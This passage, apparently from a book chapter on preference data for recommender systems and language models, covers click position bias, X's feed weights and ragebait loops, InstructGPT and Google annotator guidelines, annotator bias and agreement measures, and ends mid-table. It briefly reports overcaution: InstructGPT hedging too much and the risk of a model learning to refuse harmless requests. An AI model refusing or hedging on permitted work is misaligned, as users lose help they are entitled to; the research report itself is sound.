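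These pairs have the same form as an annotator's comparisons, so a developer can fit scores to them in the same way. But in every pair, the preferred result is the one displayed lower on the page, so simply reversing the order of the results would satisfy all of them. A site can avoid this problem by randomly swapping neighbouring results before displaying them, so that each appears above the other half the time.

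### Correcting for position

A site that wants to use every click, including those on the top item, needs to estimate how often people look at each place on the page. Suppose users of a recipe site look at the first place 90% of the time and at the fifth 30% of the time. The site shows a pasta dish in first place 1,000 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows a soup in fifth place 1,000 times and gets 45. The pasta gets twice as many clicks, but users who look at the soup click on it 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the pasta.

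| Dish | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Times users looked | Clicks per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, in first place | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Soup, in fifth place | 45 | 300 | 15% |

Among people who saw both dishes, the soup did better. The calculation assumes that the chance of a click is the chance of looking multiplied by the chance of clicking after a look, so dividing by the chance of looking gives the chance of clicking after a look. In training, the site gets the same effect by weighting each click by one over the chance of looking. A click on the pasta counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 and a click on the soup counts as 1/0.3 = 3.33, which brings the totals to 100 for the pasta and 150 for the soup.

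Few sites can track their users' eyes, but they can compare how often people look at different positions by moving the same dish between them. If a dish gets clicks on 9% of its showings in first place and 3% in fifth, and its appeal hasn't changed, people must look at first place about three times as often. Such ratios are enough to rank the dishes by appeal, even if the site never learns exactly how often people look at each position.

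However, the answer is quite sensitive to the estimate of how often people look at the fifth place. If they actually looked there half the time, the soup's corrected rate would be 9% and the pasta would stay ahead; at 45%, the two would be level. With 1,000 showings, chance could also easily move the soup's corrected rate by two percentage points and the pasta's by one. The problem gets worse further down the page, where one click in a place that 1% of users look at would count as much as a hundred clicks in a place that everyone looks at. Developers often cap such weights, which leaves some of the bias in place but stops a single accidental click from promoting a dish.

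The correction also assumes that position affects only whether people look. But the students in Joachims and colleagues' study favoured the top result even over a second result they had looked at about as often, so dividing by looks probably leaves the pasta's 10% too high. This strengthens the case for the soup here, but it would be a reason to doubt the corrected order if that order favoured the top item.

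### Time, habit and shared screens

Viewing time seems to avoid some of the trouble with clicks, because a misleading headline can get someone to click but is less likely to keep them watching for ten minutes. The main bias of viewing time is towards long items. A viewer who gives up on a 40-minute documentary after ten minutes has still spent more than three times as long on it as on a three-minute song she played to the end, so a system trained on viewing time would offer her more documentaries.

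Hu and colleagues avoided this by measuring the share of each programme that a household watched, which gives the documentary a score of 0.25 and the song a score of 1. But shares favour short items, since an eight-second clip can finish before the viewer has decided whether to leave. Comparing each item with others of the same length deals with both problems. If most people who start a 40-minute video stay for fifteen minutes, ten minutes is a poor result.

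Some viewing involves hardly any choice. Hu and colleagues noticed set-top boxes that stayed on one channel for hours, and suspected that the viewer had picked the first programme and then left the room or fallen asleep. They gave later programmes less weight, at a rate chosen by experiment, so that the third after a channel change counted half and the fifth almost nothing. This adjustment will sometimes be wrong, because a person can watch five programmes in a row and love them all. Videos that play automatically raise the same difficulty. For accidental clicks, a site can discard visits that end within a few seconds. These rules are meant for events that probably involved no decision, so they don't remove deliberate viewing that someone later regrets.

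Sharing an account causes a different error, because the log combines several people's choices under one name. Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for households that watched more, since the system had more data on them, but the predictions were about equally good for all households except those with almost no history. They suggest this may be because several people with different tastes often share a heavily used television. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they had no data on who was in the room. Separate profiles help if people remember to switch between them.

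Heavy users also affect everyone else's recommendations. Imagine a site with 1,000 users, of whom 50 click 200 times a day and 950 click five times. The 50 heavy users are 5% of the users but supply 10,000 of the 14,750 clicks, or 68%. Since the items' numbers come from the pooled data, heavy users largely determine which items the system treats as alike. The site could give each user the same total weight, but then a light user's click would count 40 times as much as a heavy user's, and light users' few clicks are a noisy guide to their tastes. A weighting between the two is a reasonable compromise, though where to set it depends on whether the site is meant to serve the average visit or the average person.

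### What X predicts, and how much each action counts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. X (2026) says the feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from elsewhere, and ranks them together using a model based on its Grok language model. For each post, the model predicts how likely the user is to engage with it in various ways, and X combines these predictions into one weighted score. The model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, which covered the January 2026 release.

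In August 2026 the company released much more code, including the weights. It withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The table takes the weights for users' actions from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* and the weight for viewing time from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's interpretation of the code.

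| What the model predicts | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply or quote | 5 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that the user will take that action, then adds the results. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a garden and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photograph scores (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.002 × 5) = 0.11. A provocative political post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores (0.04 × 0.5) + (0.03 × 5) = 0.17 and appears higher, although she is five times as likely to like the photograph.

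The negative weights partly make up for the missing dislikes in a behaviour log. If there is also a two in 1,000 chance that she will mark the political post "not interested", its score falls by 0.086, which puts it below the garden post. Twitter's 2023 release also gave such feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as welcome because users could improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want. But this depends on people using the button. Someone who is annoyed by a post and scrolls on leaves much the same record as someone who found it mildly interesting.

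Viewing time has a small weight per second, but it adds up. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 125 seconds of predicted viewing contribute as much as a like predicted with certainty. A long thread predicted to hold a reader for a minute gets 0.24 from viewing alone, while a joke predicted to take three seconds gets 0.012. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately, and another that looks for posts people will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that the company hadn't disclosed how much influence either would have, and that a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can. Short posts are also easier to finish, so the two models may favour different lengths.

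The company decides that a reply is worth ten likes, which nothing in the log can show, and it often revises such decisions. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, and that the weight for a like had reached 0.708. Nobody seems to have checked his figures independently. If they are right, the same predictions about the same person would have produced a different feed four months later, even if what she wanted had not changed.

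### When angry replies count as interest

The high weight on replies matters because people reply to things they hate. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, studied 715 American users recruited in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and the feed of accounts they followed. Posts from followed accounts tended to match participants' stated values, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them, as Bai (2026) reports in *L'algoritmo di X premia quello che ti fa arrabbiare*. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from anything else.

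Epstein describes the result as a loop in which a user replies to say that a post outrages her, and the system treats the reply as interest and shows her more such posts. The effect was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because they replied more to posts they disagreed with, or because the site had more right-wing posts to show them.

People may want to see posts that conflict with their stated values, as when someone who values tolerance reads intolerant posts in order to argue with them. The case for the loop is stronger because Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted much of it. He wrote in August 2026 that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of the same, and that the reply predictor was the largest cause of "ragebait". X had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and he claimed that this had cut ragebait by an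 order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him but adds that its own writer's feed suggested otherwise. Settling the dispute will take better evidence than Bier's claim or one writer's feed.

The company has apparently gone further since. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies, and it describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards those posts' ranking. He couldn't confirm that this was switched on. Both changes are attempts to judge what a reply means from its context, because the reply alone doesn't show this.

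### Learning only from what the system displayed

A subtler feedback loop can arise without anger. Suppose 12% of people who look at a lemon tart would click on it, against 10% for an apple pie. A recipe site shows each to 100 people, and by chance the tart gets seven clicks and the pie gets ten. If the site then shows only the dish with the better record, the pie's recorded click rate will stay around 10%, and the tart's will stay at 7% because nobody sees it again. More traffic will make the estimate for the pie more precise but won't correct the one for the tart.

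Weighting clicks by position can't correct for items the site never displays, because the method divides by the chance that someone looked at the item, and that chance is zero.

A large feed shows a user only a small fraction of the posts it could. According to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*, X's system first picks out a few thousand candidate posts for a user. Social Media Today reports that the average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. The posts she doesn't see produce no evidence about her preferences. Her responses to the ones she does see go into the record of 128 posts that the model uses to make its next predictions. If the system has never shown her anything about sailing, her record will look the same whether she likes sailing or is indifferent to it.

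Popular items gain most from this loop. Hu and colleagues' model was far more accurate for popular programmes than for obscure ones, and it tended to recommend familiar programmes for which it already had plenty of data. Those recommendations then produce still more data about the same programmes. The loop also affects testing. If the old logs contain only clicks on the pie, a new model that would have recommended the tart can't score any better for it on those logs. An A/B test avoids this problem because real users see the new model's choices.

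The usual remedy is to display some items whose appeal is still uncertain. If the recipe site gives the tart 5% of the next 10,000 looks, it can expect about 60 clicks from those 500 looks. The tart's record then rises to 67 clicks in 600 looks, or 11%, and it overtakes the pie. X appears to do something similar for new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. According to Mick, it may show these posts to strangers at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. Most of the uncertain items will turn out worse than what they replaced, so users see some worse items during these trials. Without the trials, though, the site mostly collects data on items it already guessed users would like.

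## Writing instructions for paid annotators

Developers have to guess what each click in a behaviour log meant, but they can choose the question that paid annotators answer. Developers set out this question in annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators what counts as a better answer. The wording matters a great deal, because the same person can give opposite labels to the same two answers when the question changes.

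### From screening test to finished comparison

InstructGPT's instructions are still a standard example because developers publish so little about this work. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how they were collected.

OpenAI found candidates through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The screening test had four parts:

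- Candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several answers to a customer's prompt, and OpenAI again compared the results with its researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to prompts that needed tact, which the researchers marked out of seven.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a broad team.

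Ouyang and colleagues set soft cutoffs for applicants of about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of six for the writing, then made the final choice subjectively. Such a test favours people who already judge as the researchers do, so any later agreement between annotators and researchers is partly a result of the selection.

The roughly 40 people hired went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The annotator rated each answer from 1 to 7 overall and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The annotator then ranked all the answers to that prompt from best to worst. The reward model learned only from these rankings.

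An annotator who ranks nine answers in one sitting produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model fitted them too closely after a single pass and predicted new choices less well. OpenAI therefore kept each prompt's pairs together as one training example. To save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so an annotator who misread a prompt could spoil all 36 pairs, with no second ranking to reveal the mistake.

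OpenAI also changed the instructions during the project. It told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what Ouyang and colleagues said "we really care about". Training for those priorities would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which depends on the application, and the model might have learned to refuse harmless requests too. An answer that gave a user exactly what he asked for, even something dangerous, could therefore be preferred in training but not in the final evaluations. The excerpt OpenAI published comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, so it doesn't show what annotators were told when they compared answers for training.

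Even in the final evaluations, annotators could prefer a more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. For example, they could choose a full packing list for a camping trip with one small mistake over a correct list of three items, but they shouldn't choose a full list of drug doses with a small mistake over a shorter correct one.

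OpenAI also made smaller changes. It rewrote confusing passages, and it stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because annotators had to speculate too much about how customers would use the answer. Labels from different months may therefore reflect slightly different questions, so it is worth storing the version of the instructions with every label.

OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers didn't test their explanation by training a model without the instruction.

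### Three questions about the same two answers

Depending on the guidelines, an annotator may have to apply a rubric (a list of criteria), guess what the user would want, or state their own preference. Suppose a tenant types "text to my landlord, boiler still broken, 3rd time asking", and the assistant drafts two messages. Draft A reads: "The boiler is still broken and this is the third time I've asked. Send someone by Friday or I'm calling the council." Draft B reads: "Hi! Sorry to bother you again. The boiler still isn't working. Could you send someone when you get a chance? Thanks so much!"

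The developer's rubric gives one point each for mentioning the broken boiler, mentioning that this is the third request, asking for a repair, staying polite, and adding nothing the tenant didn't supply. Draft A earns the first three points but loses the other two for its threat and its invented deadline. Draft B loses only the point for mentioning that this is the third request, so it wins four points to three.

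| Instruction | Label | Reason | What the label is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rubric | B | Four points to three | Whether the drafts meet the developer's standard |
| Guess what the tenant would want | A | Someone asking for the third time probably wants to be firm | The tenant's wishes, as far as a stranger can infer them |
| Say which you would rather send | B | This annotator dislikes confrontation | The annotator's own taste |

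The rubric is the easiest of the three to check, and two annotators applying it will probably agree. But the result depends heavily on how the developer wrote the rubric. If the developer removes the point awarded for adding nothing, the drafts tie at three each. If the developer also counts the third request double, Draft A wins four to three.

Asking annotators to guess what the user would prefer focuses on the right person, but they may guess wrong. For example, they may not know whether the tenant gets on well with her landlord and has to see him every day. When annotators report their own preferences, they are the best authority on the answer, but the developer then needs annotators whose tastes resemble its users', since a blunter annotator would have picked Draft A.

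InstructGPT's final evaluation instructions combined all three. Annotators had to judge whether an answer was truthful, whether it was harmful, and whether it followed the user's intention. In borderline cases, they had to consider which output they would "rather receive" from a customer assistant. These criteria could conflict in the boiler example. OpenAI discouraged answers that assumed extra context, such as an email reply that made up an excuse for missing an event. That rule counts against the Friday deadline, but the tenant's likely intention favours Draft A. The finished comparison records only which draft ranked higher, so nobody can tell later which instruction decided it.

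The format of the question can also change the label. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and at another time saw the two answers together and chose one or neither. The same person reached the same result in both formats only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the preference reversed, and in the remaining 28% the person had a preference in one format but not the other.

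When two people both used the side-by-side format, they gave the same label 59% of the time. By that measure, changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing the person, though outright reversals were more common between people, at 19%. The study didn't have anyone repeat the same format, so some of the 40% mismatch between formats may be ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, and tighter wording might have made labels from the two formats agree more often.

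### Google's stand-ins for searchers

Google has long paid people to judge search results on behalf of its users. About 16,000 outside contractors do this work, according to the company's overview of its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (May 2019) had a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User". In the same section of its *General Guidelines* (2025), Google asks raters to represent people in their "locale", meaning a language and region. They must set aside their own preferences, religious beliefs and political views, and turn off ad blockers so that they see each page as an ordinary visitor would.

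Google breaks the task of guessing what a searcher wants into steps. Annotators first consider what a search could mean and how many people would intend each meaning. Most Americans who type "apple" want the computer company, some want the fruit, and very few want a city of that name. Annotators then consider what the person is trying to do. Someone who asks whether egg salad is healthy wants to know about calories and fat, so a recipe without nutritional information isn't a reasonable result.

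An annotator who doesn't understand a search should research it, but without relying on Google's top results. Those results may omit some of the search's meanings, and relying on them would make the judgements partly a copy of the ranking they are supposed to test. If the annotator still doesn't understand the search, he should hand the task back.

Google collects two scores from its annotators. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, judged against a long set of written standards. Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person searching, on a five-level scale from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet". A carefully tested egg salad recipe could score high on Page Quality and low on Needs Met for the question about health, and a single preference label would not show that difference.

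The quality standards cover more than what the searcher wants. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* quotes a list of what Google trains its annotators to look for: effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy. A reader with a good answer may not care how much human work went into it. Google may still want to reward effort to discourage mass-produced pages, but that is a view about what the web should contain, and Google has to defend it as one.

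Google (2023) stated that the labels don't directly influence ranking, while Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, writes that the company uses them to test and train its rankings. These statements can both be true, since the 2025 guidelines explain that no single rating can move a page up or down, but that ratings provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving the search engine.

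Instructions for handling indecision can shift the results. Google tells annotators not to struggle with a Page Quality score. If they can't decide between two scores, they should use the lower one, and if they are torn between three, they should use the middle one. Suppose annotators hesitate between "Medium" and "High" on 200 of 1,000 pages. They would record all 200 as "Medium", even if on reflection they would have rated half of them "High". The rule saves time and makes the scores more consistent, but an analyst who didn't know about it would underestimate how good the annotators thought the pages were.

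### What annotators lack

However good the instructions are, the annotator knows less than the person who wrote the prompt, and often doesn't know why they wrote it. Half of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data were no longer than 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, and a quarter were no longer than 20 tokens. Annotators also couldn't see where the customer would use the answer. They marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure excludes prompts they misunderstood without noticing.

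The annotator also has little chance to try the answer. The tenant sends her text and finds out whether a plumber comes, while the annotator can only judge whether the text looks likely to work. For some tasks he could test the answer, for instance by running code, if he has the tools and the job allows him the time.

Many questions need knowledge that annotators don't have. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip these, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Skipping is better than guessing, but it presumably removes many specialised questions from the data, leaving the reward model with few examples of the questions on which users most need expert help.

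Time is the other constraint. An annotator can judge an answer's fluency just by reading it, but has to look up a date or a dose to check it. Annotators in a hurry tend to rely on what they can judge quickly.

### Confidence, length and other surface cues

The clearest evidence of this comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

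Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers planted some texts that answered a different request, and crowdworkers marked these down more than 97% of the time. However, the crowdworkers also judged the planted texts to contain more factual errors and self-contradictions, although answering a different request doesn't make a text false. A bad general impression had apparently affected their judgement of separate faults, so asking directly about facts doesn't entirely solve the problem.

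In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found more.

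The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, and they concede that the checks weren't strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023, and today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the remaining ones harder for annotators to find.

Assertiveness and overall marks were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but this doesn't show that the tone caused the high marks, since good answers may sound more assertive. Someone who trusted technical wording would have been partly right, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language in their own checks.

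Lambert lists other common biases, including preferences for longer answers and certain formatting, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than most. Length bias can still be hard to identify, because annotators may prefer a longer answer for the good reason that it contains more information. A developer could test whether annotators reward length itself by padding some answers with sentences that add nothing and checking whether annotators prefer the padded versions.

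Instructions can help a little. Google warns its annotators against rating pages by whether they "look" good and notes that a page that seems poor at first may prove good on careful inspection. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and annotators who know the subject. A developer could also have one group check facts and another choose between answers. But none of this works if annotators don't have enough time to check the claims.

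### Rubrics, published standards and AI judges

Some instructions are precise enough that a developer can apply them without an annotator. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for one poem with that rule and one without it, and records the first as the preferred answer to the full request. In mathematics, the developer can record a correct answer as preferred to an incorrect one. Such labels are cheap and reliable for what they measure, but the goldfish label shows only that a poem obeyed the rule, not that anyone would enjoy reading it.

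For requirements that a simple program can't check, a developer can have an expert write the rubric and an AI model apply it. A doctor might decide that a good answer about a child's fever should ask the child's age, give the warning signs and base any dose on weight. The model checks each answer against those points, so the doctor writes the criteria once and doesn't have to read every answer. But because she writes them before seeing the answers, an answer gets no credit for a useful point she didn't think of.

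Developers can also draw on broader documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how each company wants its assistant to behave. An AI judge can compare two answers against a passage from such a document, much as a contractor would. Publishing the document lets outsiders see the standard, but not how faithfully the judge applies it or how much of the training depends on it. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, largely because human data is expensive and difficult to collect.

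AI judges need checking against people. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label their 720 pairs. The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators agreed among themselves, which the researchers think may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity. The models' choices correlated moderately with people's, but the models agreed poorly with people on how much better the chosen answer was. Newer models may do better, but agreement between two AI judges is still weak evidence that users would agree with them.

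Guidelines for human annotators now also cover answers written by AI. In September 2025, Google added examples to its guidelines for AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its search results. The new examples seem to follow those Google already had for other boxes on the results page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

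Developers who still buy human comparisons can correct the instructions as they go. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the developer and vendor agree on a detailed document, then the vendor delivers a batch each week for about six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches. Corrections are much easier with an AI judge, because the developer can rewrite a sentence and relabel the whole dataset.

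A bad sentence in the instructions is also more dangerous when an AI judge applies them. A contractor who notices that the boiler rubric favours an apologetic text for a tenant making her third request can object in the chat room. An AI judge that only fills in the scores will choose the apologetic text every time, and people may mistake that consistency for quality.

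## Choosing annotators and handling their disagreements

Two people can follow the same instructions and still prefer different answers, so a developer has to decide whom to hire and what to do when annotators disagree. The developer can correct a label if the annotator misread the request. But if the annotator simply likes shorter answers than a colleague does, changing the label discards a preference that some users may share.

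### Who worked on InstructGPT

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. About three-quarters of them were under 35, nobody was over 64, and 17 had a degree. Men and women replied in nearly equal numbers. The nationality percentages fit four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Ten people described themselves as Southeast Asian, probably including the Bangladeshis, since the published categories don't include South Asian.

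So few annotators replied that each person moves a percentage by about five points, and those who didn't reply may have differed from those who did. A survey like this also can't show whether the group chose unusual answers.

To test whether a reward model can predict the choices of annotators it wasn't trained on, OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the new annotators, compared with 72.4% for the annotators it was trained on. The small drop suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of particular annotators. But all the annotators came from the same vendors and had passed the same screening test, so the experiment gives little evidence about people who would never take such a job.

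### How much demographics explain

Researchers have since recruited much broader groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on a subject that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". No guidelines defined a good answer, so participants applied their own standards. However, they were working for pay and probably had little further use for the answers.

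Participants' backgrounds predicted some of what they asked about. Older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people. Of the demographic effects on topics that the researchers tested, 11% passed a test that only about 1% should pass by chance. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked similar things, and those who asked practically the same question disagreed about the answers. One set of near-identical questions, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

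The ranking of the models also depended on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa and another fell seven places among those in Asia. These shifts may be partly due to chance, because rankings from a random sample of 100 people were so noisy that the top ten models were nearly level. Kirk and colleagues reported that three features of the answers (length, formatting and refusals) together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but this figure does not measure how much the differences between participants explained.

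Safety judgements provide a cleaner comparison between groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 for careless work, which left 104 judgements of each conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects. Because everybody judged every conversation, a difference between groups can't come from their having seen different ones.

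Even in a conversation chosen to illustrate a large difference between Black and White annotators, race predicts individual verdicts only moderately well. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of the 25 White annotators called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every White one would be right for 32 of these 48 people. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone, the best guess that ignores race, would be right for 25.

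Homan and colleagues also analysed a larger set of ratings from 252 annotators in the United States and India. They used a multilevel model, which estimates the tendencies of groups while allowing for differences between individual annotators and between conversations. Without that allowance, one strict annotator's ratings of 350 conversations would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence that her group was strict.

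Some effects appeared only for particular combinations of traits. Race and gender interacted strongly among South Asian and East Asian women, which an analysis that considered race and gender separately would miss. However, dividing annotators more finely soon makes the groups very small. Education also appeared to have a distinctive effect among Indigenous annotators, but there were only ten of them, so a few individuals could have produced this result.

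Annotators' preferences are also hard to predict from their nationality. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose among four language-model answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The researchers selected some sets of answers to contrast religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others to contrast individual autonomy with economic and physical security. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned each way on both contrasts. A developer that adjusted its assistant to a country's average would still misjudge many people there.

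The same team then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in those five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so it is easier to distinguish a person's consistent preferences from a one-off choice.

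These results support recruiting annotators widely, since a narrow group can miss differences that matter, but they don't justify using a demographic label to predict what one person wants. A developer that hires one 60-year-old Brazilian woman learns her preferences, and would need many more people like her to generalise about Brazilian women of that age.

### Answers that are too alike

Recruiting a broad group of annotators helps little if the answers they compare hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers on the screen are secular, both groups have to choose among them, and their choices can't show this difference.

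When the researchers drew four answers at random from the same model, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. When they instead asked a single model to write four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

They also tested whether the difference affects training. An AI judge picked whichever answer to PRISM's prompts better fitted a chosen value, such as secularism, and they trained models on those picks. Models trained on PRISM's original answers expressed the chosen value better than untrained models only about half the time, which is close to chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge supplied all the labels, so disagreement among annotators can't explain the poor results with PRISM's answers. The judge also scored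 the trained models. At worst, it was wrong on roughly a fifth of hand-labelled pairs, but its mistakes affected both versions of the experiment.

A developer that finds little disagreement among its annotators should therefore check the answers before concluding that everyone wants the same thing.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. This can mislead because two people who choose at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

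kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each chooses answer A half the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 25% of pairs and both would choose B on another 25%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

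Now suppose the two annotators still agree on 73% of items, but both use one label, such as "safe", 80% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.73 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.16. Agreement of 73% can be respectable or little better than chance depending on how often each label is used, so a report of agreement should also give the share of each label.

The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Selecting people for their agreement with researchers evidently hadn't made them agree more among themselves. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a figure in the low seventies doesn't by itself indicate careless work. InstructGPT's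 annotators could also record ties, which changes how much agreement to expect by chance, so 0.46 is only a rough estimate of their kappa.

The choice of measure can change which group looks most consistent. In DICES, White annotators agreed most when agreement was measured by the share who chose their group's most popular label, while Latino annotators agreed most by inter-rater reliability, a type of measure that usually corrects for chance. A group that labels nearly everything "safe" will score high on the first measure even if its members disagree about the difficult conversations.

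Researchers can also easily raise agreement without improving the data. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When their annotators compared two chatbot answers side by side, kappa was 0.43. It rose to 0.72 after the researchers removed the 13% of pairs on which the two annotators differed most. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but removing the largest disagreements was bound to raise agreement, and the rise doesn't show whether the discarded labels were mistakes.

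High agreement among annotators does not show that their labels are right. If they all trust a confident tone, they will agree in favouring a wrong answer that sounds confident.

### Error, unclear tasks, taste and values

Kappa treats all disagreement alike, although the right response depends on the cause. Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg, and two annotators disagree about which of two replies is better. There are at least four possible reasons:

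| Cause | What might have happened | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator didn't notice that a reply recommends 30 minutes | Verify the fact, or show him the pair again | Correct the label |
| Unclear task | One assumed a soft-boiled egg and the other a hard-boiled one | Add the missing detail and see whether they still disagree | Clarify the prompt, or reward a reply that covers both |
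| Different taste | One likes a single sentence and the other wants an explanation | See whether each makes similar choices on other prompts | Keep both labels and record who gave them |
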